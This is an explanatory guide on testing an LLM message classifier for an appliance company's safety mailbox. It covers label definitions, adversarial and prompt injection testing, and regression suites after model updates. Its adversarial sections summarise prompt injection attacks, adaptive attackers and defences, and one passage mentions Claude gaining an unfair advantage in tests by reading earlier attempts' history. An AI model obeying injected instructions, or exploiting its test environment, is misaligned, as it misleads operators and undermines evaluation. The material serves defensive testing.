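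Wrongly labelled examples can override an unchanged codebook. The researchers restored the original definitions and swapped the two labels only in the examples. Llama-3.3-70B then moved 79% of the Pakistani reports it had previously put in either class to the other class. The figure was 20% for the protests and 9% for the party platforms. The definitions had some influence, but the amount varied by task.

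If the appliance company decides that a melted plug now counts as a fire, it should therefore update its labelled examples as well as its criteria. The prompt may contain three old messages about melted plugs, all labelled ROUTINE. The company has to relabel or remove these, and do the same in any archive from which the system retrieves examples.

### Better criteria and steadier decisions

A fuller codebook might make a model follow the criteria more closely. He and colleagues tested the detailed codebook described earlier, which they call enriched, and a compact one of short definitions. Macro-F1 was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with the compact codebook, and 0.633 with the enriched one. All four models did best with the enriched codebook, though for one of them the gain over the compact version could be close to zero.

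The tests with altered codebooks were less encouraging. Reversing the entries changed 21.2% of decisions with the enriched codebook and 25.5% with the compact one. Accuracy with the enriched codebook barely moved, so nearly all the changes there either cancelled out or replaced one wrong label with another. A second dataset had only two labels, cooperation and conflict, just as the mailbox has only URGENT and ROUTINE. Reversing the entries still changed 13.6% of decisions on that dataset with the enriched codebook.

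With generic labels, the weighted F1 was 0.566 for the compact codebook and 0.519 for the enriched one. With swapped labels, it was 0.105 and 0.081. The enriched codebook's extra guidance made the models more accurate and somewhat less sensitive to order, but it did not help when the labels changed. There are no margins of error, so the small declines could be due to chance.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised scores on these tests to 0.625 with generic labels and 0.152 with swapped ones, but lowered macro-F1 in the main comparison to 0.477. Written reasoning therefore seems to help small models somewhat when label names are misleading, though they still got most swapped-label cases wrong.

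### How much weight can these tests bear?

A test by He and colleagues gave the name AID to the definition of a threat, which no company would do. For a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree, a model with the swapped codebook answered THREATEN. A person might give the same answer and report a misprint, but nobody knows how often, because neither He and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues gave the altered codebooks to human coders. A low score on swapped labels is therefore poor evidence that a model would ignore a sensible amendment. Mishra and colleagues also point out that their audit changes only the label of each class and keeps its meaning, whereas a real revision usually moves a boundary between classes.

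He and colleagues report a more specific fault in their swapped prompts. They renamed the entries but left the original names in the instructions, in some definitions and in the sample answers. The definition of protest now carried the name MOBILIZE, but the model was still instructed to label a protest that makes a request as PROTEST. A model that answered PROTEST was therefore following part of its prompt. These contradictions may have contributed as much to the low scores as the familiar meanings of the names did.

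The audit by Mishra and colleagues may have a milder form of the same fault. They left the text of each entry unchanged, and the entry for riots that Halterman and Keith print refers to violent political demonstrations by name. However, a further control supports the view that familiar names matter. When they kept the new definitions and old-label examples but replaced the names with neutral identifiers, Llama-3.3-70B's score on the protests rose from 0.28 to 0.45 and Mistral-7B's from 0.22 to 0.48. On the Pakistani reports, each model gained only about 0.03.

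Companies should choose label names that agree with the criteria. For the safety mailbox, INJURY_OR_FIRE would be a better label than URGENT, which could lead the model to flag a broken heater in January. It's fine for a well-chosen name to help the classifier, as long as someone checks the name whenever the criteria change.

### What is known about larger models

These results come from open models that are now old and mostly small, and Halterman and Keith expected newer models to surpass their figures soon. There is less evidence on larger models, and it comes from different kinds of experiments.

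*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, on detecting toxic comments. It gave the models definitions from different datasets, a more realistic change than swapping names. For example, one definition counted only attacks on people's identity, while the labels followed a broader notion of disruptive behaviour. The wrong definitions shifted the decisions systematically, so the models were responding to the definitions they were given. This suggests that models are more likely to respond to a change that stays close to a label's ordinary meaning than to one that contradicts it.

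But the definitions had a limited effect on decisions. The researchers first gave the models only the name of the task and collected the errors. Adding correct definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvement corrected only 34.8% of them. With two possible labels, tossing a coin would correct half of the errors, although it would also spoil half of the correct decisions. Errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct. In some of these cases the label in the data may have been wrong, but probably not in most.

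Casanova and colleagues also suggest a simple check to run first. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Across 54 pairs of model and dataset, similarity had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy, after adjusting for differences between datasets. That is too weak to predict how a particular model will do, but the company could still ask its model what makes a message to a product safety mailbox urgent. If the answer mentions elderly customers without heating, the company could look for errors in messages about them.

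In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tested models with expert-written, LLM-written, altered and swapped definitions, and concluded that models' use of the definitions is "neither guaranteed nor consistent". Explicit definitions helped more on specialised tasks than on general ones, where models often relied on what they had learned in training. A product safety mailbox involves both, since it has a specialised rule about closed cases and an everyday idea of what an injury is.

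*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested much newer models, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, on posts from Bluesky. It gave them different amounts of the platform's moderation policy, from 242 words of label descriptions to the full text of about 3,000 words. More detail roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 random posts and GPT-5.6 reached 0.41.

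The policy text clearly affected the decisions, but this doesn't establish that the models applied its rules. When the models had only label descriptions, they flagged far too much, so any text that made them more cautious would have improved their precision. A better test would compare the real policy with an equally long one with some rules changed. The researchers did not try this, and they describe the effect of policy changes on the models' decisions as an open question.

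They did find one model that was hard to redirect, Llama Guard 4, a version of Llama 4 that Meta trained to detect unsafe content under a fixed set of categories. On the random posts, its F1 was 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, whereas the ordinary Llama 4 reached 0.44 with that policy. This fits what Mishra and colleagues found about fine-tuning, although a single model is weak evidence.

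None of these experiments tests whether a current frontier model's decisions change accordingly when individual rules are swapped or edited. The closest evidence is the test by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, in which the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fell by more than half when policies with exceptions were replaced with similar ones in an invented vocabulary. Losing familiar words clearly made the task harder for these models too, but an invented vocabulary also makes a policy harder to understand. The results for small models are therefore a good reason for a company to test a frontier model, but it can't use them to predict how that model will do.

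### Are the model's reasons evidence?

Halterman and Keith warn that a model's explanation need not reflect how it arrived at its answer. A classifier that answers "ROUTINE, because the case is closed" may not have applied the rule about closed cases. An explanation that comes after the label can't have influenced it. Reasoning that comes first can influence the label, but the model may still have been likely to give that label from the start and have generated reasons to support it.

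The Bluesky researchers gave models posts on which Bluesky's own moderation had already acted, and asked for a short justification and the passages of the policy that supported it. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5, another open model, never cited 47.5%. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored them. The two models tended to cite the same rules when they chose the same label and differed more when they disagreed, when each could usually find a passage to support its decision. For one crude post about Christ, Gemma pointed to the attack on a religious group and chose "intolerance", while Qwen pointed to the language and chose "rude".

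Two of the researchers independently judged which model had better supported its decision, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.25). If experts can't agree on whether a passage supports a decision, the presence of a suitable passage is weak evidence that the model applied the criteria.

A stated reason is more useful as a prediction to test. If the classifier labels a message ROUTINE and gives the closed case as its reason, the company can delete the clause about closed cases from the criteria and run the message again. The label should now be URGENT. If it stays ROUTINE, the clause didn't decide the label, or at least not alone. Reasons also help people find faults in the criteria. If a model repeatedly calls a cough "not an injury", the criteria's author can see that "injury" needs a definition.

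The model's stated confidence can't replace such a test. Casanova and colleagues asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every decision, and the score didn't fall when they supplied the wrong definition. A model may also fail to flag a contradictory or incomplete rule. Halterman and Keith point out in *What is a protest anyway?* that human annotators would ask what a vague category means, while an LLM can accept it without asking.

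### Adding and removing an exception

For the mailbox, the most useful of the seven tests is the one with the elephants, because it resembles what the company will do when it edits its rules. The clause about closed cases can take the elephant's place. The company prepares two versions of a message and two versions of the criteria:

| | Criteria without the clause | Criteria with the clause |
|---|---|---|
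| "The iron burned my arm. My case is still open." | URGENT | URGENT |
| "The iron burned my arm. My case is now closed." | URGENT | ROUTINE |

The second row matters most. A classifier that answers URGENT both times ignores the clause. One that answers ROUTINE both times may habitually treat closed cases as less important, and it would get full marks in any test that used only the current criteria. The minimal pairs for edge cases, including the three reports about a hunger strike, change only the text, so they can't reveal this habit.

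The company should also try an exception that the model could not have guessed. In a test copy of the prompt, it might add that messages about the K20 kettle are ROUTINE because a separate recall team reads them. A model relying on the everyday meaning of "urgent" would have no reason to treat a scalded foot differently because of the kettle's model number. If "My K20 kettle scalded my foot" becomes ROUTINE and the same message about a K30 kettle stays URGENT, the new sentence almost certainly caused the change.

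A few such messages show whether an edit can work at all. To measure how well a planned change works on real mail, such as the one about melted plugs, the company can run the improvement cases under the old and new criteria. Suppose the cases include 60 messages about melted plugs that were ROUTINE and should now be URGENT, and the classifier changes 54 of them to URGENT. The success rate is 90%, with a Wilson interval from 80% to 95%. The company should read the other six, because old examples in the prompt or an unclear sentence may have kept the classifier from changing them.

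The edit shouldn't affect any other message, but suppose the decisions on 30 of the remaining 2,000 change anyway. Some decisions change even between two runs with the same criteria, and the results on reordered codebooks suggest that almost any alteration to the prompt will change a few more. The company can measure both effects. It runs the old criteria twice and finds, say, six changes. It then adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about the department's office hours, and finds 25. In that case, most of the 30 changes come from editing the prompt at all, and rewording the sentence about plugs would not prevent them.

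The company can also replace URGENT and ROUTINE with neutral names and reverse the order of their definitions. It needs to change the names throughout the prompt, including the sample answers, and in the code that reads the label, to avoid the contradictions in the study by He and colleagues. If the decisions change mainly on messages like the one about the 91-year-old mother, the word "urgent" has been influencing them, and the company can choose a better name.

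These tests show how decisions respond to particular edits. They don't reveal what happens inside the model, as Mishra and colleagues say of their own audit. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues more generally that if a model can behave differently when it detects signs of a test, finitely many tests of its behaviour can't establish what it will do elsewhere. A simpler limit for the mailbox is the number of possible edits. The four clauses can each be present or absent, which gives 16 versions of the criteria, not counting rewordings. A classifier that followed the rule about K20 kettles may still overlook the next exception, so the company has to test that one too.

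## How is the classifier tested against people who want to mislead it?

Most people who write to the safety mailbox only want to report what happened, but a few have a reason to influence the label. A customer waiting for a refund would hear back sooner if the classifier labelled her message URGENT. If repair contractors forward customers' reports to the mailbox, a contractor whose faulty repair caused a fire would prefer the label ROUTINE. An adversarial case is an input that someone writes to make the classifier decide wrongly.

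The error rate on the archive doesn't show how often people who want to mislead the classifier would succeed. The mailbox classifier wrongly flags 2% of routine messages, but that is an average over ordinary customers' messages, and the refund customer can choose her words to get flagged. If she finds a wording that works, she can use it every time, much as spammers adapt to filters. If 1,000 others copy it from a forum in one month, the safety officer's 586 flagged messages become nearly 1,600.

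Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, had several models sort 200 encyclopedia entries into four categories. Two of them, gpt-6-luna and Kimi-K3, each classified 99.5% of the unaltered entries correctly. The researchers then ran nine hostile versions of each entry, about 1,800 in all. These changed 739 of gpt-6-luna's decisions to the label the attacker wanted, but only 36 of Kimi-K3's.

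An archive may also contain too few hostile messages to test on. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that a detector found hidden instructions in 2,030 of 196,682 real résumés, or about 1%. A random sample of 300 would contain about three such résumés. The company therefore needs a separate set of adversarial cases.

### Disguise and prompt injection

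Some hostile senders disguise content so that it seems to fall outside the criteria. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) tested content moderation by repeatedly rewriting harmful content while keeping it readable. On average, 80.3% of these attempts got past the leading LLMs.

Lying is a different problem. If the refund customer invents a burn, her message still reports an injury, so URGENT is the correct label under the criteria. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) likewise excludes invented qualifications from its tests when they are stated openly, because they are a matter of truthfulness.

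Other senders include text that the model may take for an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack on databases. Programmers can prevent the older attack by sending the database its commands separately from the customer's data, so that it never runs the data as a command. An LLM has no such separation, because it receives the criteria and the message in one prompt, as a single series of tokens, and predicts the next token. Training can make a model favour the operator's instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will follow them, and David C thinks the problem may never be fully solved.

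Injected instructions can have a large effect when nobody has taken precautions. In an experiment in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), the grading prompt had no protection against them, and essays containing one scored on average 6.43 points higher on a 27-point scale.

A company should test the classifier separately against altered inputs and injected instructions. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), one model for image tasks was misled by only 3.2% of altered images but by 45.7% of injected instructions.

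### Harmless and hostile versions of one message

Each test starts with an ordinary message that has a known label. A tester writes a hostile version that should get the same label, and the company runs both through the classifier. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 190 of 200 URGENT messages, but labels the hostile versions of 19 of those 190 as ROUTINE. The attack success rate is 19 out of 190, or 10%. The other ten messages don't count because the classifier had already mislabelled the originals. The company needs a separate set of ROUTINE messages to test the refund customer's attack, which aims to get them labelled URGENT.

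Some of the 19 changes may be ordinary flips. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured such flips before testing eight systems on tasks such as content moderation and phishing detection. When they sent the same moderation requests again, the five general-purpose LLMs changed 4.8% to 8.6% of their decisions. Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, changed only 1.0%. If an attack appears to succeed 5% of the time against one of these LLMs, all of those changes may be ordinary flips. Adding harmless text of the same length as the attack gives a second baseline, as with edits to the criteria.

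One group of hostile texts got none of the harmful requests past Jev in the moderation test, but made it miss 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it had previously caught. Another text made Llama Guard 3, an older safety model from Meta, miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught, but had no effect on Jev.

Attack success rates also need to be read together with ordinary recall. Without an attack, Jev caught 62 of 100 phishing emails. The strongest attack text got 29% of those through, leaving about 44 caught. Three open models in the GLM family caught 77 to 81 without an attack and lost only 8% to 11% of those, leaving about 70 or more.

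Two problems in the study by Li and colleagues could affect any test of this kind. In the moderation test, adding the most successful text to requests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had blocked got 56% of them through, compared with 9% for Jev. However, the added text also changed what the message asked for, so letting it through wasn't necessarily a mistake. A person should check that each hostile version still deserves its original label. The second problem was that an LLM used to prepare some of the hostile versions silently refused 43% of the requests. The incomplete set showed a large difference between Jev and the other models, which disappeared once the missing versions were added.

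The company should test the exact settings it uses. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attack on a résumé screener as successful if the candidate's rating rose above that of the unaltered résumé. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded in about 95% of cases with minimal reasoning. With high reasoning, they succeeded in 17% to 26%, depending on where in the résumé the hostile text was.

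### Innocent messages that look hostile

A defence can be an extra instruction in the prompt, further training, or a separate detector that checks messages first. Any of these can stop attacks simply by treating every message as suspect. A customer might write, "Your manual says to disregard the red light during the first use. I did, and the heater burned my hand." She is only quoting the manual, but if a detector blocks her message, the company loses an injury report.

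The test set therefore needs innocent messages that quote or discuss instructions. One such set is NotInject, from *InjecGuard* (2024), which has 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three words typical of attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several safety models on it. One model, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, while two other models had no false alarms.

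Artificial sentences may still be too easy. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) report that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of the harmless security-related texts they had taken from public collections. Training detectors on harmless texts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on their own difficult examples, but many remained on the public texts. None of the detectors they trained reached an F1 of 0.95 while flagging 10% or fewer of the public texts at any threshold. These texts were chosen to be difficult, so the false alarm rate on ordinary mail would probably be lower.

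Even a low rate matters when attacks are rare, because most of a detector's alarms can then be false, as the mailbox classifier's are.

Mu and colleagues found that an instruction to reject anyone who tried to cheat lowered the attack success rate by 10.1 percentage points but raised wrongful rejections by 12.5%. Special training did somewhat better, lowering the attack success rate by 15.4 points and raising wrongful rejections by 10.4%. How much a defence harms the handling of legitimate cases seems to depend on the model. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tested a defence for LLMs that detect phishing sites and found that, when the model was capable enough, the defence did little harm to its judgment of legitimate but unfamiliar sites.

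### Testers who adapt

A fixed list of adversarial cases takes few resources to run and allows fair comparisons between versions of a classifier. But it contains only attacks that people devised before seeing the defence, and the people who build defences often know the list. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) criticises the testing of several published defences, which were reported as successful after tests on a limited set of known attacks.

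An adaptive tester, which may be a person or a program, tries something, looks at the result and tries again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used both kinds, and its human testers could watch the system's responses in real time. Defenders can adapt too. The organisers of *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge to mislead an LLM mail assistant, strengthened its defences between two phases in response to failures they had seen.

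Attacks can succeed much more often when they are adapted to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. For defences built around one small model, the attacks' average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of the defences that had seemed strongest against fixed attacks failed to stop up to 50% of the adaptive ones.

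In a test with news articles, Yao and colleagues raised an alarm whenever a classifier had low confidence in its label. This defence was reasonable because decisions changed by an attack tended to be less confident than ordinary ones. But some ordinary articles are also hard to classify, so the researchers had to set the alarm's confidence threshold fairly low to avoid flagging at least 95% of them. At that level, the alarm missed between 51% and 70% of the changed decisions, depending on the model. When the researchers wrote hostile text to evade the alarm, it missed 99% to 100%. The first range is rough because they used only 100 articles to set the threshold, but there is little doubt that the alarm fails against text written to evade it.

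Testers who adapt their attacks don't always achieve much. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) gave Jev 510 cases in which it had to choose an assistant's next action. The original attacks made it choose the attacker's action in 1.8% of cases, and an automatic search with 24 further attempts per case raised this to 3.5%. The search kept whichever text had worked best so far. Because that text could have succeeded by luck, Wu and Lim tested each selected text five more times and required at least three successes.

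An adaptive test result should always include the number of attempts and what the tester could see. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Hiding the classifier's probabilities may not help much. In a search by Li and colleagues, testers who saw only the resulting action succeeded on 4 of 50 requests against Jev, compared with 5 of 50 when they also saw the probabilities. A customer of the appliance company sees neither the action nor the probabilities, but she can infer the action from how soon she gets a call.

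### OpenAI's instruction-conflict tests

A classifier trained to apply written policies might be expected to resist instructions in the text it classifies. OpenAI's October 2025 report on the gpt-oss-safeguard models gives a reason to check. In a test called "prompt injection hijacking", a user's message tried to make the model produce a phrase that the system message forbade unless a secret condition was met. These are the shares of tests that each model passed:

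| | Safeguard model | General model it was built from |
|---|---|---|
| 120b | 0.728 | 0.780 |
| 20b | 0.512 | 0.639 |

Both safeguard models did worse than the models they came from, although OpenAI had trained them to prioritize the system message over the user's. The larger one also did worse at protecting a forbidden phrase in a related test (0.807 against 0.912), but better at keeping the system message secret (0.993 against 0.832). OpenAI says more research is needed to explain the generally weaker results.

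These tests used the safeguard models for chat, which OpenAI doesn't recommend, rather than for classification. The scores therefore don't show how often a hostile message would change a label. They are still relevant because OpenAI's recommended classification prompt relies on the same division between system and user messages. A company that uses one of these models should run the paired test on its own criteria.

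### After a clean pass

If the classifier resists all 500 adversarial cases, the rule of three would put its true failure rate below 0.6%, provided the cases were a random sample of what hostile senders will write. But they are only what the testers thought of. If the testers made the 500 cases by adding each of five hostile texts to 100 messages, they tried only five attacks. A clean pass supports the claim that this version of the classifier resists these cases. If the testing was adaptive, it also supports the claim that testers with a certain amount of skill, time and access failed to mislead the classifier.

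The company should therefore also limit what a wrong label can do. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code and a simple rule from an online discussion: when an LLM processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. The mailbox classifier doesn't need to read customer records or issue refunds, so it shouldn't have permission to do either.

Fixed labels help in the same way. If the code accepts only URGENT and ROUTINE, no message can make the classifier do anything else. But a hostile sender may want one of those two labels, and the code can't tell a wrong ROUTINE from a right one. This differs from the tests in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), where an automatic attacker tried to make LLMs reveal secrets and ordinary code could recognise a leaked secret. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while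 checking the output with that code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

Another option is to ask several models, which helps only against texts that don't mislead most of them. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which attacks evaded single defences 32% to 67% of the time but evaded committees of seven different models as little as 10% to 19% of the time. In the news test by Yao and colleagues, however, when their strongest text misled one model, a second model also chose the attacker's label 99% to 100% of the time.

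To see what damage a misled classifier would do, the company can replace the classifier's answer with the wrong label in a test copy of the pipeline and follow what happens. This doesn't require writing any hostile text. A false URGENT takes a minute of the safety officer's time, and a limit on alerts from each sender keeps one person from filling her day. A false ROUTINE leaves a fire report in the queue for a week. If that is too long, reports from contractors, who have a motive to hide fires, could go to a person regardless of the label.

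## How does a regression suite show what a change has broken?

Most of the tests so far lead to an edit, such as adding a sentence about smoke, renaming a label or removing old examples from the prompt. Each edit can break decisions that used to be right. A regression suite is a fixed set of test inputs that the company reruns after every change to find those decisions. The name comes from software engineering, where a regression is a fault in something that worked before the change.

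### What can change

The company changes the wording of the prompt, the criteria, the examples, and the code that splits messages and parses the model's answers. Other changes come from outside, as when customers write about new products or the provider replaces the model. A suite with fixed inputs can reveal the effects of all these changes except those in what customers write about, which the company has to watch for in live traffic.

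Companies often have to change models whether they want to or not. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, reports that providers have been withdrawing models roughly every 12 months, and that every product built on a withdrawn model has to move to another before the withdrawal date.

Moving to a new model can break the code around it without anyone noticing. *When the Model Retires* (2026) describes a manual review of the records of 180 migrations in open-source applications, which found silent failures in 14 of them. In one application, the error-handling code replaced the retired model's error message with a fixed answer, so the application identified every dog as a golden retriever. Similarly, if the mailbox's code files unreadable answers under ROUTINE, a retired model would cause every report of a burned hand to go to the weekly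 queue. In other applications, changing the model's name wasn't enough because the new model rejected a setting such as the temperature. The company should therefore run at least part of the suite through the whole decision pipeline.

### Building the suite

The largest part of the suite is a sample from the archive, say 1,000 messages labelled under the current criteria. The company adds the edge cases, the adversarial cases and every past failure. When the safety officer finds a missed injury, someone replaces the names in the message, confirms the label and adds the message to the suite.

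Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because changes to a new system usually have large effects, which a small test can detect. The mailbox classifier is past that stage, and a loss of two percentage points on 50 cases is only one case.

Each past failure also needs a counterpart with the opposite label. Anthropic learned this when it tested its chatbot's decisions about when to search the web, because a model that searches for everything would score well on a test containing only questions that need a search. A suite that includes the missed message about a cough and a humidifier should also include a ROUTINE message about a humidifier. Otherwise someone could fix the miss by making the classifier flag every message that mentions a humidifier.

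The company should report the archive sample separately, since only that part resembles real mail. Past failures also make a new version look better than it is. They are in the suite because the current version got them wrong, so almost any change, even a random one, will seem to improve results on them.

### Replaying a routing agent

Suppose a routing agent handles each message in three steps. It looks up the customer's case record, decides whether the message reports a new injury or fire, and chooses a destination. If each step is right 97% of the time, errors are independent, and any error misroutes the message, the agent sends about 91% of messages (0.97³) to the right place.

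A test that checks only the destination could show that the score fell from 91% to 88% without showing which step caused the fall. It could also miss a fault entirely. Suppose an edit makes the agent fetch the wrong customer's record more often. Most cases are open, so the wrong record usually leads to the same destination as the right one, and the score barely changes. The fault then appears when the agent fetches someone else's closed case for a customer with a new burn.

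To test each step alone, the company gives it the correct results of the earlier steps. It then runs the whole chain and checks the final action. If every step scores 97% but the chain scores 85%, the steps are probably passing information on incorrectly. For example, the first step may return a date in a form that the second one misreads.

These tests need stored tool results. When the message about the melted cable arrived in March, the customer's case was open. If the agent looks up the record today, the case may be closed, and the expected destination will no longer be correct. So the suite keeps a copy of the March record, and test code returns it whenever the agent looks it up. The same code intercepts the final action and records "alert the safety officer" without sending the alert.

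A new version may request something that the old one never did, such as a search by email address instead of order number, and the test code will have no stored answer. A frozen copy of a small part of the database can answer many such requests, and the company should count the rest as unresolved rather than passed. Stored results can also go out of date when the real database changes its format, so a few tests should use a live test copy.

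Step checks can be too strict. Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect. For the mailbox, the check on the first step should pass if the agent established that the case was open, whichever search it used. Anthropic also advises starting every run from a clean environment. In some of its own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the history of earlier attempts.

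Replay can make testing fast enough to use for every model change. The video-editing company Descript built a replayable test from real user projects. It measures quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours, according to Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026).

### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose the company edits the prompt and runs both versions on the 1,000 archive cases. The old version is right on 940 and the new one on 945. Because both versions classified the same messages, the company can match the results case by case:

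| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 910 | 30 | 940 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |

The gain of five is the difference between 35 repaired decisions and 30 broken ones. The other 935 cases say nothing about which version is better, since both versions were right or both were wrong. McNemar's test uses only the 65 that differ. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a repair as a breakage, like the toss of a coin. With *b* broken and *c* repaired decisions, the test computes

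(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 35)² / 65 = 25/65 ≈ 0.38.

When two versions are equally good, this number exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for evidence of a difference. Equally good versions would produce a value of 0.38 or more in over half of comparisons, so the test gives no evidence that the new prompt is better or worse. With 65 differing decisions, the split would have to be at least 41 to 24 to pass the threshold.

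The approximation is poor when few decisions differ, so the company should then calculate the coin-toss probability directly. If the new version had repaired five decisions and broken none, the chance of five tosses all landing the same way would be 1 in 16. That is stronger evidence than repairing 35 and breaking 30, though the gain in accuracy is the same.

Finding no evidence of a difference doesn't show that the two prompts are equally accurate. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −1.1 to +2.1 percentage points, so the new prompt could be about a point worse.

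Someone still has to read the 30 broken decisions, because McNemar's test counts them all equally. They may be unrelated borderline messages, or 12 of them may be new injuries from customers with closed cases, all missed because of the same new sentence. If those 12 injuries were missed and the 35 repairs only corrected false alarms about requests for manuals, the change raised accuracy but made the system miss more injuries. The company should also run the test separately on the URGENT cases, where the broken decisions are misses.

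### What model updates have broken

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2024, first published in 2023), Ma, Yang and Kästner gave early evidence that updating a model can make a prompt less accurate. They had five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models label 1,000 comments from news sites and 174 GitHub discussions among programmers as toxic or non-toxic. They wrote four prompts and treated each of the ten pairs of models as an update from the older to the newer. In 58.8% of the comparisons, the newer model was less accurate with the same prompt. On average, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong.

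Some of the ten pairs skip several versions, which exaggerates what a company would see if it took every update in turn. In Ma and colleagues' accuracy table, half of the comparisons between successive releases (16 of 32) show a loss. Accuracy on the news comments can also mislead, because only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic. A program that called every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, more than any model did with any prompt. Changes in accuracy there mostly reflect how many harmless comments a model flagged, though Ma and colleagues report similar results for F1.

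The same update could help one prompt and harm another. Between the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the news comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two examples. Developers who called the model by its general name received this update automatically. In the GitHub set, 90% of the predictions that became wrong were on toxic discussions, which made up less than half of the set. For a mailbox, a similar pattern would mean that recall fell sharply while accuracy fell only modestly.

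Researchers have since measured newer models, mostly small open ones. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of releases, the latest from April 2025. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice examination, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: right answers lost | GSM8K: right answers lost |
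|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 234 of 826 (28.3%) | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27.4%) | 45 of 1,075 (4.2%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |

Even Gemma 2, which was far more accurate than its predecessor, got wrong a quarter of the MMLU-Pro questions that the older model had answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the older models got only 28% to 42% of the questions right. Qwen2.5 solved about 91% of the mathematics problems, and its successor got few of those wrong. A mailbox classifier that gets 94% of its cases right is closer to the Qwen2.5 example, so it is realistic for a change to break 30 of 940 previously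 correct cases.

Sheng and Lu also tested two ways a company might find or limit the broken decisions without labels, but neither replaces a labelled suite. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, low confidence in the new model was a good sign that the answer had become wrong. But a company without labels doesn't know which old answers were correct, and across all the questions, low confidence was only slightly better than chance at identifying answers that had changed from right to wrong. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three settings they report.

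There is much less evidence about the hosted models that companies use most. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) had Google's Gemini classify 12 mathematics tasks before and after an update from 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. It classified seven tasks correctly each time, but after the update it got three of the original seven wrong and three others right. With only 12 tasks, some or all of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

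### The same input, run again

Some decisions change even when the model, prompt and cases stay the same. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version of a 2023 GPT model disagreed with itself on 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. At rates like these, 28 to 70 decisions in 1,000 would differ, so this variation could account for all 65 in the example. The company should run the old version twice before attributing any changes to the new prompt.

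At temperature zero, the variation comes from rounding, because the size of a server's batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, and that order can change the rounded result. For example, if a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 twice would give 1,230, because each sum would round back down. Adding the two 4s together first would give 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240.

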